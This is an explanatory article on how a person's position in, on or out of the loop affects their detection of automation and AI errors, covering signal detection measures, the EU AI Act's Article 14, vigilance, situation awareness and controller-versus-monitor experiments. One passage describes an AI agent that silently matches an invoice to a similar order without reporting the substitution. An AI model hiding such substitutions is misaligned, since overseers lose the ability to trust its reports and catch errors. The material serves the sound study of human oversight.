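# In, on or out of the loop: how a person's position affects their ability to catch automation and AI errors

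## What it means to be in, on or out of the loop

People who study automation use three phrases to describe a person's position in a partly automated process. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce its result without their contribution, such as a control input or an approval. A person is on the loop if the system acts by default while they watch and can stop or change what it does. A person is out of the loop, whatever their formal role, if they neither act nor follow the process closely enough to intervene in time. The phrases have long been used in the debate over autonomous weapons. A 2012 Human Rights Watch report distinguished weapons that a human must set off, weapons whose action a human can stop, and weapons that act with no human involved. Computer scientists, lawyers and psychologists now apply the same phrases to AI, often with different meanings. The practical question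 is whether a person in one position notices failures more often, or sooner, than a person in another.

A company might pay its suppliers with an AI agent, which is an AI model that carries out a multi-step task by itself, using tools such as a browser or a command line. The agent opens each invoice, matches it to an order, looks up the supplier's bank account and sends the money. The company's bookkeeper could do part of this work, such as the matching, and leave the transfer to the agent. The bookkeeper could instead approve each payment before it is sent, watch the payments on a screen with a stop button, or check them on the bank statement a week later. If a forged invoice carries a criminal's account number, a bookkeeper who does the matching or approves the payments sees the invoice before any money moves. A bookkeeper watching the screen has to react before the transfer goes through.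 One who checks the statement a week later can only try to recover the money and prevent the next loss.

The loop in these phrases is a control loop, in which someone observes a process, decides, acts, sees the result and adjusts. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes human oversight as a second loop around the loop that does the work. Overseers monitor the task, assess the risk, decide, and intervene or leave things alone, and what they do changes what they see next. This outer loop can break at any step. For example, a bookkeeper might miss a forged account number because they never see account numbers, or spot it but lack permission to block the payment.

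### Gates and switches

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, define "in" and "on" the loop causally, by what happens if the person does nothing. A person is in the loop if no output can take effect without them, and on the loop if the system produces its output anyway but they could prevent, modify or override it. These arrangements are next to each other on a well-known ten-level scale of automation. At level 5 the computer acts if the person approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes within a set time. Baum and Laux argue that the person's role changes in kind between these levels, although they are only one step apart on the scale.

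Baum and Laux's test puts a mandatory sign-off in the loop even when it has become routine. A bookkeeper who clicks "approve" four hundred times without reading is still in the loop, because no payment would leave without the click. If the bookkeeper instead studies a live screen and lets every payment pass, they are on the loop and make no causal difference to those payments. Baum and Laux do not regard such watching as idle, because the bookkeeper would have stopped a bad payment if there had been one.

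People on the loop can exercise their control at different times, and Baum and Laux distinguish three modes:

- In the synchronous mode the person can intervene before an output takes effect. Elapsed time is not the test. If payments sit in a queue until Friday evening and go out unless the bookkeeper strikes one, the bookkeeper is a synchronous overseer with a delay.
- In the asynchronous mode the person reviews logs or samples afterwards and corrects the system's future behaviour. The weekly audit belongs here. The auditor is out of the loop for any single payment and on the loop for the payment process as a whole.
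- In the anticipatory mode the person sets limits in advance, such as a ceiling on payments to new suppliers, and revises them in the light of how the system behaves.

Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed a real case of asynchronous oversight for three months. Eight university tutors reviewed the chat logs of an AI learning assistant that 159 statistics students used, long after the students had read the answers. Each tutor was expected to comment on at least five conversations a week. The course team used these comments to update the assistant only once, and the tutors remained unsure whether their work made any difference. A study of eight people cannot establish how common this is, but it illustrates how a person in a corrective position may not see the result of their work, which is the last step of the control loop.

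One person can hold several positions at once. In Baum and Laux's example of an automated car, the driver must confirm each lane change, which makes the driver a gate for that decision. The car reroutes around traffic by itself unless the driver objects, so the driver is a switch for routing. Emergency braking happens too fast for anyone to correct, so the driver can influence it only in advance, through settings such as the braking system's sensitivity. Saying that someone is "in the loop" is therefore incomplete without specifying the decision.

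Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) draw the lines differently in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*. They model the person as an oracle, a device from the theory of computation that a program can consult while it runs, and count the consultations that can change the result. A route planner that offers the driver one route to accept or reject leaves only "trivial monitoring", because the driver can only halt the process. A planner that offers several routes allows an "endpoint action", and one that keeps consulting the driver as it plans allows "involved interaction". On this view, a bookkeeper who may only approve or refuse a payment has much the same role as a watcher with a stop button. Chiodo and colleagues focus on how far the person shapes the output, which is reasonable if the aim is a result that reflects human values. Baum and Laux's question is more useful for catching errors, because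 a payment is delayed if the bookkeeper overlooks a request for approval but goes through if the watcher overlooks a warning on a live screen.

### Distance and attention

The words "in", "on" and "out" combine three kinds of distance that can vary separately. A person's distance from the action depends on how much of the work they do. Their distance from the information depends on how much of the evidence reaches them, and in what form. Their distance in time is the delay between a failure and their chance to respond.

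A bookkeeper who approves payments from a list of names and amounts is close to the action and to the moment of payment, but far from the information needed to spot a forged account number, because the list doesn't include account numbers. An auditor who sees the original invoices and bank statements a week later may be better placed to recognise the forgery. Gaube and colleagues treat access to information, timing and the ability to act as preconditions of oversight. In their account, monitoring suffers when the relevant cues are "hidden, delayed, or fragmented across systems", and intervention needs authority, skill and an action that is still available. An experiment that moves people from one position to another may change their distance from the information, the moment and the action all at once, in which case we can't tell from its result which change mattered.

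Information can also be easy to reach but of little use as a check. Baum and Laux ask whether the person could have formed the same judgement independently. If the agent misreads an invoice and then writes the summary that the bookkeeper approves, the summary contains the same error, and the bookkeeper has no second source to compare it with.

A person's formal position also doesn't determine what they pay attention to. Sterz and colleagues (2024), whose account Chiodo and colleagues take up, say that an effective overseer needs an adequate understanding of the system, the self-control to act on their own judgement, the power to intervene, and intentions that fit the purpose of the oversight. A job description can grant only the power to intervene. A watcher who stops following the screen drifts out of the loop, whereas an approver who stops reading remains in the loop but lets everything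 through.

*TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor, describes a tool that police in Durham, England, introduced in 2017 to estimate a suspect's risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision about custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the tool's recommendation. The briefing uses a borrowed term, "quasi-automation", for such arrangements. Frequent agreement does not by itself prove that the officers had stopped thinking, because the tool may often have been right. Finding out would require knowing what they did when it was wrong.

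### How to measure detection

Error detection means noticing that the system has failed or is about to. It differs from diagnosing the fault and from correcting it. A bookkeeper may notice that an invoice looks odd without working out why, or may identify it as a forgery but find that the bank cannot recall the money.

Researchers usually describe a reviewer's performance with two rates. The hit rate is the share of errors that the person flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of correct actions that the person flags. Both are necessary because a test that scores only hits "rewards suspicion" (*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, 2026). A reviewer could get a perfect hit rate by flagging every action, without being able to tell errors from correct actions.

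Signal detection theory, which psychologists have used since the 1960s, converts the two rates into two separate measures of the reviewer, sensitivity and the decision criterion. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed it as a framework for human oversight of AI. The theory assumes that each action arouses some degree of suspicion in the reviewer. Wrong actions arouse more suspicion on average than correct ones, but the two bell-shaped distributions overlap. Sensitivity (d′) measures how well the reviewer can tell wrong actions from correct ones. It is the distance between the centres of the two distributions in standard deviations, and zero means the reviewer is guessing. The decision criterion (c) is the level of suspicion at which the reviewer flags an action. It is measured from the midpoint between the two centres, so a positive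 value means the reviewer is reluctant to flag.

The formulas are short. Let H be the hit rate, F the false alarm rate, and z the function that converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.05) is about −1.64. Then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

Now suppose that the agent takes 1,000 actions, of which 10 are wrong, and that two reviewers check all of them.

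| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| False alarm rate | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Errors caught, out of 10 | 7 | 4 |
| False alarms, out of 990 correct actions | about 50 | about 10 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 2.17 | 2.07 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.56 | 1.29 |

Reviewer A catches nearly twice as many errors as reviewer B, but the two are almost equally good at telling a wrong action from a right one. The difference is that A needs less suspicion before flagging an action. A finds three more errors than B but raises about 40 more needless queries, so a company should prefer A if a missed error does more harm than about 13 needless queries. Only one in eight of A's flags points to a real error. Overall accuracy is a poor guide here, because someone who approves everything unread scores 99%, compared with about 95% for A and 98% for B.

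The distinction matters for remedies because a warning to be more careful may only shift the criterion, whereas better information may raise sensitivity. Experiments can measure the two separately. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, asked people to identify blast cells, abnormal white blood cells that often indicate leukaemia. One group of twelve novices began with feedback after each image. When the share of blast cells fell from a half to a fifth, their criterion rose sharply, meaning that they became more reluctant to report a blast cell, but their sensitivity (d′) showed no measurable change. Twelve people are too few to rule out a small change in sensitivity.

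Many studies in this field include few errors by design, so small numbers are a common problem. Chance could easily produce a difference of seven against four catches out of ten. The formula also fails for a reviewer who catches all ten, because z(1) is infinite. The usual correction adds half a hit and one error to the counts, which turns ten out of ten into 10.5 out of 11, or about 0.95. Researchers can also get more information from each judgement by asking how confident the reviewer is. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026), people who checked face-recognition matches answered on a scale from −3, certain that the photographs showed different people, to 3, certain that they showed the same person. Researchers can use such answers to calculate a hit rate and a false-alarm rate at every threshold on the scale, and then a measure of sensitivity that does not depend on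 any single criterion.

Calculating any of these figures requires knowing which actions were wrong. That is easy to establish for a forged invoice, but to identify an unfair decision, the researcher must first choose a standard of fairness, as Langer and colleagues point out. Under a different standard, some hits would count as false alarms.

The rates also don't measure how long detection takes. Detection latency is the time from the start of a failure to the person's response, and a person's position limits how short it can be, however attentive they are. A payment waits for its approver, so no money leaves if the approver is slow. If the bank executes a transfer 30 seconds after the agent orders it, a watcher who reacts after 40 seconds detects the error too late to prevent it. An auditor who checks every Monday finds a Tuesday error after six days at the earliest. The failure may also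 start well before the payment. If the agent overwrites a supplier's account number in the company's records on Monday and pays on Thursday, the latency runs from Monday, and an approver who checks Thursday's payment against those records will find that the numbers match.

### What Article 14 requires of overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, as published on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, monitor it for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and halt the system with a stop button or similar control. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's advice, or on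 the absence of a warning, instead of looking for evidence oneself. For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

Baum and Laux read this as a demand for a working switch. They contrast it with Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation, which restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing and which a perfunctory gate might satisfy. Article 14 sets no hit rate, false alarm rate or latency that an overseer must achieve, and Baum and Laux concede that there is no agreed measure of "safe enough". In *Automation bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) object that the Act, by focusing on providers, does not adequately address how design and context cause automation bias. The objection is strong in the bookkeeper's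 case, because the employer decides how many payments one person must approve in an hour.

The requirement does not apply yet. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it in July 2026. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market before those dates come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

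## Theories of why distance should hurt or help error detection

Article 14 assumes that a person who watches a system can notice when it fails. Psychologists and engineers have several theories comparing watching with doing, and most predict that people further from the work miss more errors or notice them later. A few predict the opposite for certain kinds of error. Several of the mechanisms they propose can affect the same person at once.

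### The controller's advantages and handicaps

Wickens and Kessel (1977), in *The Effects of Participatory Mode and Task Workload*, analysed what a person needs in order to notice that an aircraft or similar system has stopped responding normally. The person needs an internal model of how the system normally responds and how much its responses usually vary, and at least one channel of information about what the system is doing now. Evidence of a mismatch between the two builds up until it passes the person's threshold for reporting a fault.

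More time helps only up to a point. If a fault persists, the person gradually comes to expect it, so what they see differs less from what they expect. A bookkeeper who doesn't question a supplier's odd new invoice in the first month may see it as normal by the third.

A pilot flying by hand should have a more precise model of how the aircraft will behave than someone watching an autopilot. The pilot knows what they asked of the aircraft and can compare it with what the aircraft did. The watcher sees the aircraft move but can't easily tell the autopilot's correction from the effect of a gust. Because the watcher's expectations are vaguer, a fault has to be larger for them to notice it. The pilot can also test a suspicion by moving the stick.

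The pilot also has the advantage of feeling their own control inputs. If the aircraft starts to respond differently, the pilot has to move their hand differently and may feel this change before anything looks wrong.

But the same correction can hide the fault. Once the pilot has adapted, the aircraft flies normally and the display looks normal. Only the feel of the stick still differs, and people tend to give less weight to feel than to sight when the two conflict. Wickens and Kessel mention that an earlier researcher, McDonnell, had noticed people successfully adapting to a change without detecting it.

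The measure of sensitivity, d′, makes this trade-off concrete. If two channels carry independent evidence and a person combines them ideally, then:

d′ (combined) = √(d′₁² + d′₂²)

Suppose a watcher who can only see a fault detects it with a sensitivity of 1.0. A pilot who sees it equally well and can also feel it, with a sensitivity of 0.5 from feel alone, has a combined sensitivity of about 1.12. But if the pilot's corrections remove most of the visible error, reducing the sensitivity from sight to 0.3, the combined figure drops to about 0.58, which is lower than the watcher's.

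Controlling also takes attention that a watcher could use to look for faults. Wickens and Kessel expected the controller's disadvantage to shrink when people have other tasks as well, because a competing task draws more attention away from an undemanding job like watching. A pilot who concentrates on flying keeps taking in the information that would reveal a fault.

The analysis left open which position is better. In Wickens and Kessel's experiment, controllers noticed faults considerably faster than watchers and only slightly less accurately. Two earlier studies had reached opposite results, which Wickens and Kessel suggested was because they used different kinds of fault. Young found that controllers did better when faults changed how the system responded to the controls. Ephrath found that watchers did better, but his fault was a gradual drift off the flight path, which a pilot can correct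 without steering in a new way. If Wickens and Kessel are right, being in control helps most when the fault changes how the system responds to the person's own actions. Their explanation therefore has limited implications for office work, because clicking "approve" feels the same whether an invoice is genuine or forged.

### What people lose when they stop doing the work

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) examines the same problem on a scale of months and years, mainly in industrial plants. Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator, who typically has to watch the automation and take over when it fails. The irony is that automation removes the practice that both jobs depend on.

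Manual skill fades without use. An experienced operator brings a process smoothly to a new level with few actions, while a beginner makes it swing above and below the target. An expert who has spent a long time only monitoring may control the process like a beginner when they take over. This also makes faults harder to detect, because an operator who is out of practice and sees a reading swing can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or their own correction caused the swing.

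Knowledge of the process fades too. People retrieve knowledge more easily if they use it often, and Bainbridge argues that they develop this kind of knowledge only by using it and seeing the results. In 1983 there was already some concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which their successors would not have. If so, an organisation could move its staff from doing to watching and see little harm for years. Kessel and Wickens (1982) offer some support in *The Transfer of Failure-Detection Skills between Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Systems*. They found that skill gained by controlling a system carried over to watching it, but not the other way round.

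Operators also need an up-to-date picture of what the process is doing. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator called in by an alarm has no such preparation and, if the failure is fast, has to act on very little information.

Bainbridge also argues that nobody can verify in real time that a computer is following its rules, because it can weigh more factors than a person, and faster. The operator can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. And if the company installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is unclear why the operator's judgement should prevail when the two disagree. Bainbridge calls this an "impossible task". That seems too strong for errors that are easier to recognise than to avoid. A bookkeeper can compare an account number with the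 one in a signed contract within seconds, however many invoices the agent has read that day.

Automation can also hide a failure by compensating for it. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) gives the example of a Boeing 747 whose autopilot compensated for a failing engine. The pilot was unaware of the problem until the autopilot no longer held the aircraft, which then fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered it. An AI agent hides a failure in much the same way when it can't find the order for an invoice and matches the invoice to a similar order without reporting the substitution.

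A pilot can also mask a fault by correcting it by hand without noticing, so camouflage does not always put the watcher at a disadvantage. Its effect depends on who compensates and whether anyone can see how much compensation the system needs. Bainbridge recommends that automatic systems monitor the process for unusual movements and "fail obviously".

People who do the work themselves also miss things. Manual operators notice abnormal readings on the instruments they use for control, but Bainbridge thinks they may be as poor as watchers at noticing changes elsewhere. *Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994) describes an operating team whose patient was accidentally receiving a large dose of a drug that lowers blood pressure. The team treated the resulting low pressure well but didn't find the cause. Although they were working directly on the patient, they saw the evidence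 only when a practical step in the work, hanging another bag, led them to look at the bags on the infusion stand.

### Following decisions that someone else has made

Mica Endsley's theory of situation awareness divides a person's awareness at a given moment into three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding it, and foreseeing what comes next. A bookkeeper might fail to see that a supplier's account number has changed. They might see the change without realising that the new account doesn't belong to the supplier, or realise this without foreseeing that next month's payments will go there too.

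Endsley's *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023) gives three reasons why people lose awareness when they monitor automation. The displays may leave out information people need, their attention may lapse, and they may stop engaging mentally with the task. Endsley and Kiris, who tested this with a navigation task in the 1990s, thought the shift from active to passive processing most likely caused the loss of awareness they measured.

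According to Kaber and Endsley, a person in control plans, makes decisions, selects responses and carries them out, while a passive information processor observes the actions of another person or a computer and agrees or disagrees with them. The passive processor has to understand a decision without having done the work of reaching it, and is poorly prepared to take over if the decision is wrong.

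On this theory, approving a computer's actions is similar to watching them. Under Baum and Laux's causal test, a person who must approve each payment is in the loop, but Kaber and Endsley class accepting or rejecting a computer's actions as a form of out-of-the-loop performance. If Kaber and Endsley are right, replacing a veto with a mandatory approval will do little to improve the bookkeeper's understanding, and having the bookkeeper match the invoices would do more.

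Endsley also proposes an "automation conundrum": the more automation a system has, and the more reliable that automation is, the less likely its overseers are to know what they need to know and be able to take over. The conundrum concerns what happens once a failure occurs, and it doesn't imply that more errors get through in total. Suppose an agent makes 100 errors in 10,000 payments and the bookkeeper catches 70, leaving 30. If a better agent makes only 20 errors in the same number of payments and the bookkeeper, now less aware, catches 6, then 14 remain. The bookkeeper's detection rate has fallen from 70% to 30%, but the company loses less, unless the remaining errors are more expensive.

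The theory allows for exceptions. Endsley accepts that an autopilot may sometimes improve awareness by giving the person more freedom to look around, which makes awareness more variable instead of uniformly worse. Dao and colleagues also point out that a very high workload causes "attentional tunneling", in which the main task takes all of a person's attention. A controller in that state may miss something in the surroundings that an idle watcher would see.

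People could make up for poor awareness by looking harder if they knew it was poor. But Endsley reports a meta-analysis of 37 studies that found a very weak correlation between people's actual awareness and their own estimates of it. Asking overseers whether they are keeping up is therefore a weak safeguard.

The theory becomes circular if "lost situation awareness" is just another name for having missed something. Woods and colleagues noted in 1994 that researchers still lacked a clear, testable definition. Lost awareness can explain a missed error only if researchers measure awareness separately from performance, for example by freezing a simulation at random moments and asking people what is happening, as Kaber and Endsley did.

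*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies these ideas to AI agents. An agent's overseer has to follow its plans, tool use and intermediate results, which arrive faster than anyone can review them. The overseer is usually also the user, who has their own goal to think about. Mitchell and colleagues argue that prolonged use then erodes the skills oversight needs. Theirs is a position paper, and some of the evidence it cites concerns essay writing and critical thinking in general. That evidence supports the argument about fading skills better than it supports any prediction about who will catch a particular agent's error.

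### Long watches and rare errors

Even a skilled and well-informed watcher gets worse with time. In Norman Mackworth's classic experiments on vigilance (the ability to stay alert for occasional signals), published around 1950, people watched a pointer step around a blank dial for two hours and reported when it made a double jump. They missed roughly one jump in six during the first half hour and about one in four afterwards. Bainbridge concludes that nobody can keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour if very little happens. Mackworth's watchers still caught most of the jumps, so this is true only if "effective" means close to reliable.

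Bainbridge adds that common ways of keeping people alert can fail. An operator who has to log readings may copy down the numbers without noticing what they are. Alarms can replace human monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm system stops working.

The decline should affect a person on the loop more than one who approves each action, because every request prompts the approver to look. It might also favour someone further away. An auditor who checks a sample of payments in twenty minutes finishes before their attention fades, unlike a colleague who watches the screen all afternoon.

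The rarity of targets is a separate problem, and can make people miss them even in the first minute. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed in 2005 that people searching cluttered images, as airport baggage screeners do, missed about 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and about 30% when one in a hundred did.

Part of this effect follows from signal detection theory, without any lapse of attention. Let p be the share of actions that are wrong. Reviewers who want to make as few mistakes as possible, and who regard a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, should set their criterion at:

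c = ln[(1 − p) / p] / d′

With a sensitivity of 2 and half of the actions wrong, the best criterion, c, is 0 and the reviewer catches 84% of the errors. If 1% of the actions are wrong, c rises to 2.3 and the same reviewer catches only about 10% of the errors, but still makes fewer mistakes overall than by flagging more freely. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, c returns to 0, but the reviewer then has to query about 16% of the correct payments. The novices in Lyu and colleagues' blast-cell study shifted their criterion in this direction.

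An approver and a watcher see the same share of errors if their systems are equally reliable, so a person's position does not by itself determine how rare errors are. In practice, errors are rarer for people further from the decisions, because organisations reduce human involvement in systems that seldom fail. But if a filter passes on only suspicious payments, a distant reviewer may see a much higher share of errors than a colleague who handles every payment.

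### When checking less is reasonable

Complacency means checking an automated system less than its failures warrant. Kaber and Endsley describe complacent operators as people who trust a computer to perform flawlessly, usually because it has been highly reliable. But attention is limited, so checking a reliable system less often may be sensible. Moray and Inagaki argued in 2000 that researchers can't call operators complacent until they have worked out how often a well-informed operator should have checked. Even someone who checks at the best possible rate will miss some failures, so a miss alone doesn't prove complacency.

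The reasoning fits into one inequality. A check is worth making if

p × h × L > k

where p is the probability that the action is wrong, h is the chance that the check reveals it, L is the loss that the check would prevent, and k is the cost of the check. Suppose that a check takes £2 worth of the bookkeeper's time and reveals 70% of bad payments, and that a bad payment costs £1,000. If one payment in 100 is bad, a check saves £7 on average and is worthwhile. If one in 1,000 is bad, it saves only 70p, and the bookkeeper has better things to do.

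The argument has weak points in real workplaces. The bookkeeper has to estimate p, and someone who checks one payment in twenty will find few errors and may conclude that there are few to find. The probability may also change without warning, for example if criminals learn how the agent reads invoices. Finally, the bookkeeper does the checking but the employer bears the loss from missed errors, so they may prefer different amounts of checking.

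If people miss errors through rational inattention, meaning they choose to save their attention, they should check more as soon as they learn that errors have become common or serious. Learning this will help less if their vigilance has failed, because they are already trying.

### A weaker sense of being responsible for the result

People who supervise machines may also react less strongly to errors because the actions don't feel like their own. Psychologists call the feeling of causing an event the sense of agency. Researchers can measure it through a timing illusion in which people judge the interval between a deliberate action and its effect to be shorter than it is. Berberian and colleagues used this measure in 2012 with people supervising a simulated aircraft at several levels of automation. As the automation took over more of the task, the illusion weakened and people reported feeling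 less in control.

In 2019, Somon and colleagues looked for a related effect in the brain by recording its electrical activity while people watched either another person or an automated system do a simple task with arrows. In the easy version, both the person's and the system's errors produced a recognisable response, but a later part of it was smaller for the system's errors.

In this theory, having less control weakens people's sense of agency, which weakens their response to errors and leads them to miss more of them. The last step is the least certain, because people may still notice an error when their brain responds to it less strongly. Somon and colleagues also compared watching a machine with watching a person, rather than watching with doing. If the theory is right, showing overseers what the system is about to do might help, because they could then form the intention to do the same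 thing.

### Fixation and fresh eyes

Most of the mechanisms so far favour the person closer to the work. The main counterargument is that closeness ties people to their own earlier judgements. Woods and colleagues call this fixation. People begin with an assessment that fits the early, partial evidence, then fail to revise it as new evidence arrives. They miss the conflicting signs or explain them away.

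People who fixate may jump between explanations without ever considering the right one, keep repeating an action or rechecking a reading without making progress, or insist that everything is fine. The risk of fixation is greatest when strong early clues suggest a plausible wrong answer and only weaker, later clues suggest the right one. A bookkeeper who decides on Monday that a supplier has changed banks may take Wednesday's email from an unfamiliar address as further confirmation.

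*Behind Human Error* reports that in David Woods's research on crews handling simulated emergencies at nuclear power plants, it usually took someone with "a fresh point of view" to break an individual or a team out of a fixation. This evidence concerns mistaken diagnoses, and it gives much less reason to expect that an outsider will be better than the person at the controls at noticing a sticking valve.

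The newcomer is distant from the earlier decision but still has access to the evidence. A colleague who reads the original invoice and the supplier's email can question Monday's assumption, but one who reads only the bookkeeper's note that "the supplier has changed banks" starts from the same mistake. Woods and colleagues therefore suggest bringing in people with a different background, having some team members form their views separately, or appointing a critic. An overseer who reads an AI system's recommendation first may lose this independence, since people tend to anchor on such advice. Experiments on automation bias have examined this tendency.

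Newcomers also need time to become useful. According to Bainbridge, someone entering a control room may need up to half an hour to learn what the process is doing, which is too long if the failure takes two minutes. Newcomers may also challenge sound judgements, because some conflicting evidence is a false alarm. People who reconsider everything at each new signal never form a coherent picture.

Hindsight can make outsiders look more perceptive than they are. Woods and Cook, in *Perspectives on Human Error*, describe a study in which anaesthesiologists judged the same care substandard when they knew that the patient had fared badly, and acceptable when the outcome was neutral. Similarly, an auditor who already knows that money is missing will find the forged invoice obvious. A fair test of whether newcomers detect errors better would give them the same evidence as the first person, without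 revealing the outcome.

| Mechanism | Predicted effect of distance | When the prediction reverses or fails |
|---|---|---|
| Precise internal model and feel of one's own inputs | Slower detection | The controller is overloaded, or corrects the fault without noticing |
| Loss of skill and knowledge | Worse detection, increasingly so over the years | The watcher still has recent practice in doing the work |
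| Camouflage by automation | Later detection | The system fails obviously, or a person in control would have hidden the fault too |
| Passive processing | Poorer understanding, for approvers as well as watchers | The work is so demanding that it narrows the controller's attention |
| Decline of vigilance | More misses as the watch goes on | The distant person reviews in short sessions |
| Rarity of errors | More misses, if people step back only from reliable systems | A filter sends the distant reviewer mostly suspicious cases |
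| Rational inattention | Less checking and more misses | The overseer knows that errors are common or costly |
| Weaker sense of agency | Weaker reaction to errors | Perhaps if the overseer can see what the system is about to do |
| Fixation | Better detection of mistaken diagnoses | The newcomer inherits the diagnosis, or lacks the evidence or the time |

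## Experiments comparing people who control a system with people who watch it

Some of the mechanisms described so far favor the person in control and others favor the person watching, so theory alone doesn't show whether a pilot flying by hand notices a fault sooner than one watching an autopilot. Since the 1960s, a handful of researchers have tested this by exposing people in both positions to similar failures. Their results conflict, partly because different studies used different kinds of failure.

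### Faults that change how a system responds

In 1969 L. R. Young reported an experiment in which people had to notice sudden changes in how a system responded to its controls. For example, a stick that had set the speed of a marker might begin to set its acceleration. People who only watched took two to five times as long to notice the change as people who held the stick.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to the people monitoring. Wickens and Kessel point out that these participants were watching a display controlled by another person, who adapted to the fault.

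In *Monitoring vs. Man-in-the-Loop Detection of Aircraft Control Failures*, Ephrath and Young (1981) examined whether being busy with the controls is enough to help people detect failures. *Pilot Detection of Masked Hazards and Failures in Manual and Automated Flight* (van den Eijkel, 2023) summarises two of their experiments. In one, some participants moved a stick that, without their knowledge, did nothing, while the screen replayed another person's run. Participants who had real control noticed the change in about one second. The deceived participants took about 50% longer, and those who only watched took three to five times as long as those in control. This suggests most of the benefit comes from trying to control the system, even if the attempt has no effect.

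The other experiment had the opposite result. Participants began each deceptive run with real control, and the screen switched to a recording only two seconds before the change. Real controllers noticed the change within a second in about 70% of runs, but deceived participants and monitors needed three to five seconds to reach the same share. The sudden loss of control may have confused people, or a real link between hand and screen may matter more than the first experiment implied.

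Wickens and Kessel made the comparison fairer by using a simulated autopilot that didn't adapt to the fault and adjusting it so that it normally tracked about as accurately as the person it replaced. Five students in basic flight training each worked in both positions, keeping a cursor on a moving target themselves or watching the autopilot do so. Now and then, the stick switched from mostly controlling the cursor's speed to mostly controlling its acceleration, and the students had to pull a trigger when they noticed. A response counted as a hit if it came within six seconds, after which the system returned to normal by itself.

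Controllers responded considerably faster. But every one of the five students caught a larger share of the failures when monitoring, as these results from the runs without any other task show:

| | Hit rate, controlling | Hit rate, monitoring | False alarm rate, controlling | False alarm rate, monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student 1 | 41% | 73% | 7% | 13% |
| Student 2 | 77% | 83% | 5% | 12% |
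| Student 3 | 47% | 53% | 27% | 28% |
| Student 4 | 27% | 53% | 11% | 12% |
| Student 5 | 50% | 83% | 8% | 6% |
| Average | 48% | 69% | 12% | 14% |

The false alarm rate is the share of six-second stretches without a failure in which the student pulled the trigger. Most students gave slightly more false alarms when monitoring, but that doesn't explain the whole difference in detection. The d′ calculated from each student's rates averages about 1.2 for controlling and 1.7 for monitoring. Wickens and Kessel doubted that the assumptions behind d′ held with so few failures, and used a different measure of accuracy that showed only a small advantage for monitoring. They therefore describe controllers as "only slightly less accurate", although students missed more than half of the failures when controlling and less than a third when monitoring.

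The timing of responses may explain why the same people were faster but missed more when they were controlling the system. The controllers' detections accumulated quickly for a little over a second and then slowed, while the monitors' accumulated more steadily. Wickens and Kessel attribute the quick start to the feel of the stick, and the slowdown to the controllers' own corrections, which left less error on the screen. A controller who missed the early signal therefore found it harder to detect a later one.

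The mean detection times also make the controllers look slightly better than they were, because they exclude failures that the controllers never noticed. Which position was better depends on how quickly a fault does damage. If it takes less than two seconds, controllers have the advantage because more of their detections come early, but with six seconds available, the monitor is more likely to have caught the fault.

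A later experiment by the same researchers casts some doubt on the part played by feel. *Is Something Wrong?* (Gawron, 2019), a review for the American research organisation MITRE, reports that they gave people a stick with either no resistance or 520 grams of it. They expected the loose stick to make failures harder to detect, but it didn't. People can sense where their hand is even without resistance, so this sense of position may still help them detect failures.

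### What people carry over from one position to the other

Wickens and Kessel's students alternated between the two positions, so anything they learned while controlling could have helped them as monitors. Kessel and Wickens separated the positions in *The Internal Model*, an early report of the transfer experiment that they published in full in 1982. They divided 18 students into three groups. One group controlled for three days and then monitored for three, another monitored first and then controlled, and the third monitored throughout.

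This time the controllers were faster and more accurate. On a score that combined speed and accuracy, their lead was about five times as large as in the earlier study. The monitors performed almost exactly as before, so the larger lead came from the controllers' improvement. Kessel and Wickens suggest that the earlier students, who kept switching between controlling and monitoring, had got used to relying on their eyes and neglected what they could feel through their hands.

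If they are right, a person who alternates between doing a job and supervising it may do the job with a supervisor's habits. But the comparison is between five students in one experiment and six per group in another, and the payment scheme changed between the experiments. The new students could earn more by detecting failures well, although that should have helped the monitors as much as the controllers.

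The results on transfer are easier to interpret because they come from a single experiment. Students who had spent three days controlling became better monitors than students who were new to the task. The group that monitored for all six days showed no such improvement, so extra time in the laboratory alone doesn't explain the difference. Students who had monitored first had a small advantage on their first day of controlling, but it was gone by the next day.

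These results suggest that an organisation could train its monitors by having them do the work first. But this skill took only days to learn, and the experiment doesn't show how long the benefit lasts, since the former controllers monitored for only three days.

### Pilots following a faulty instruction

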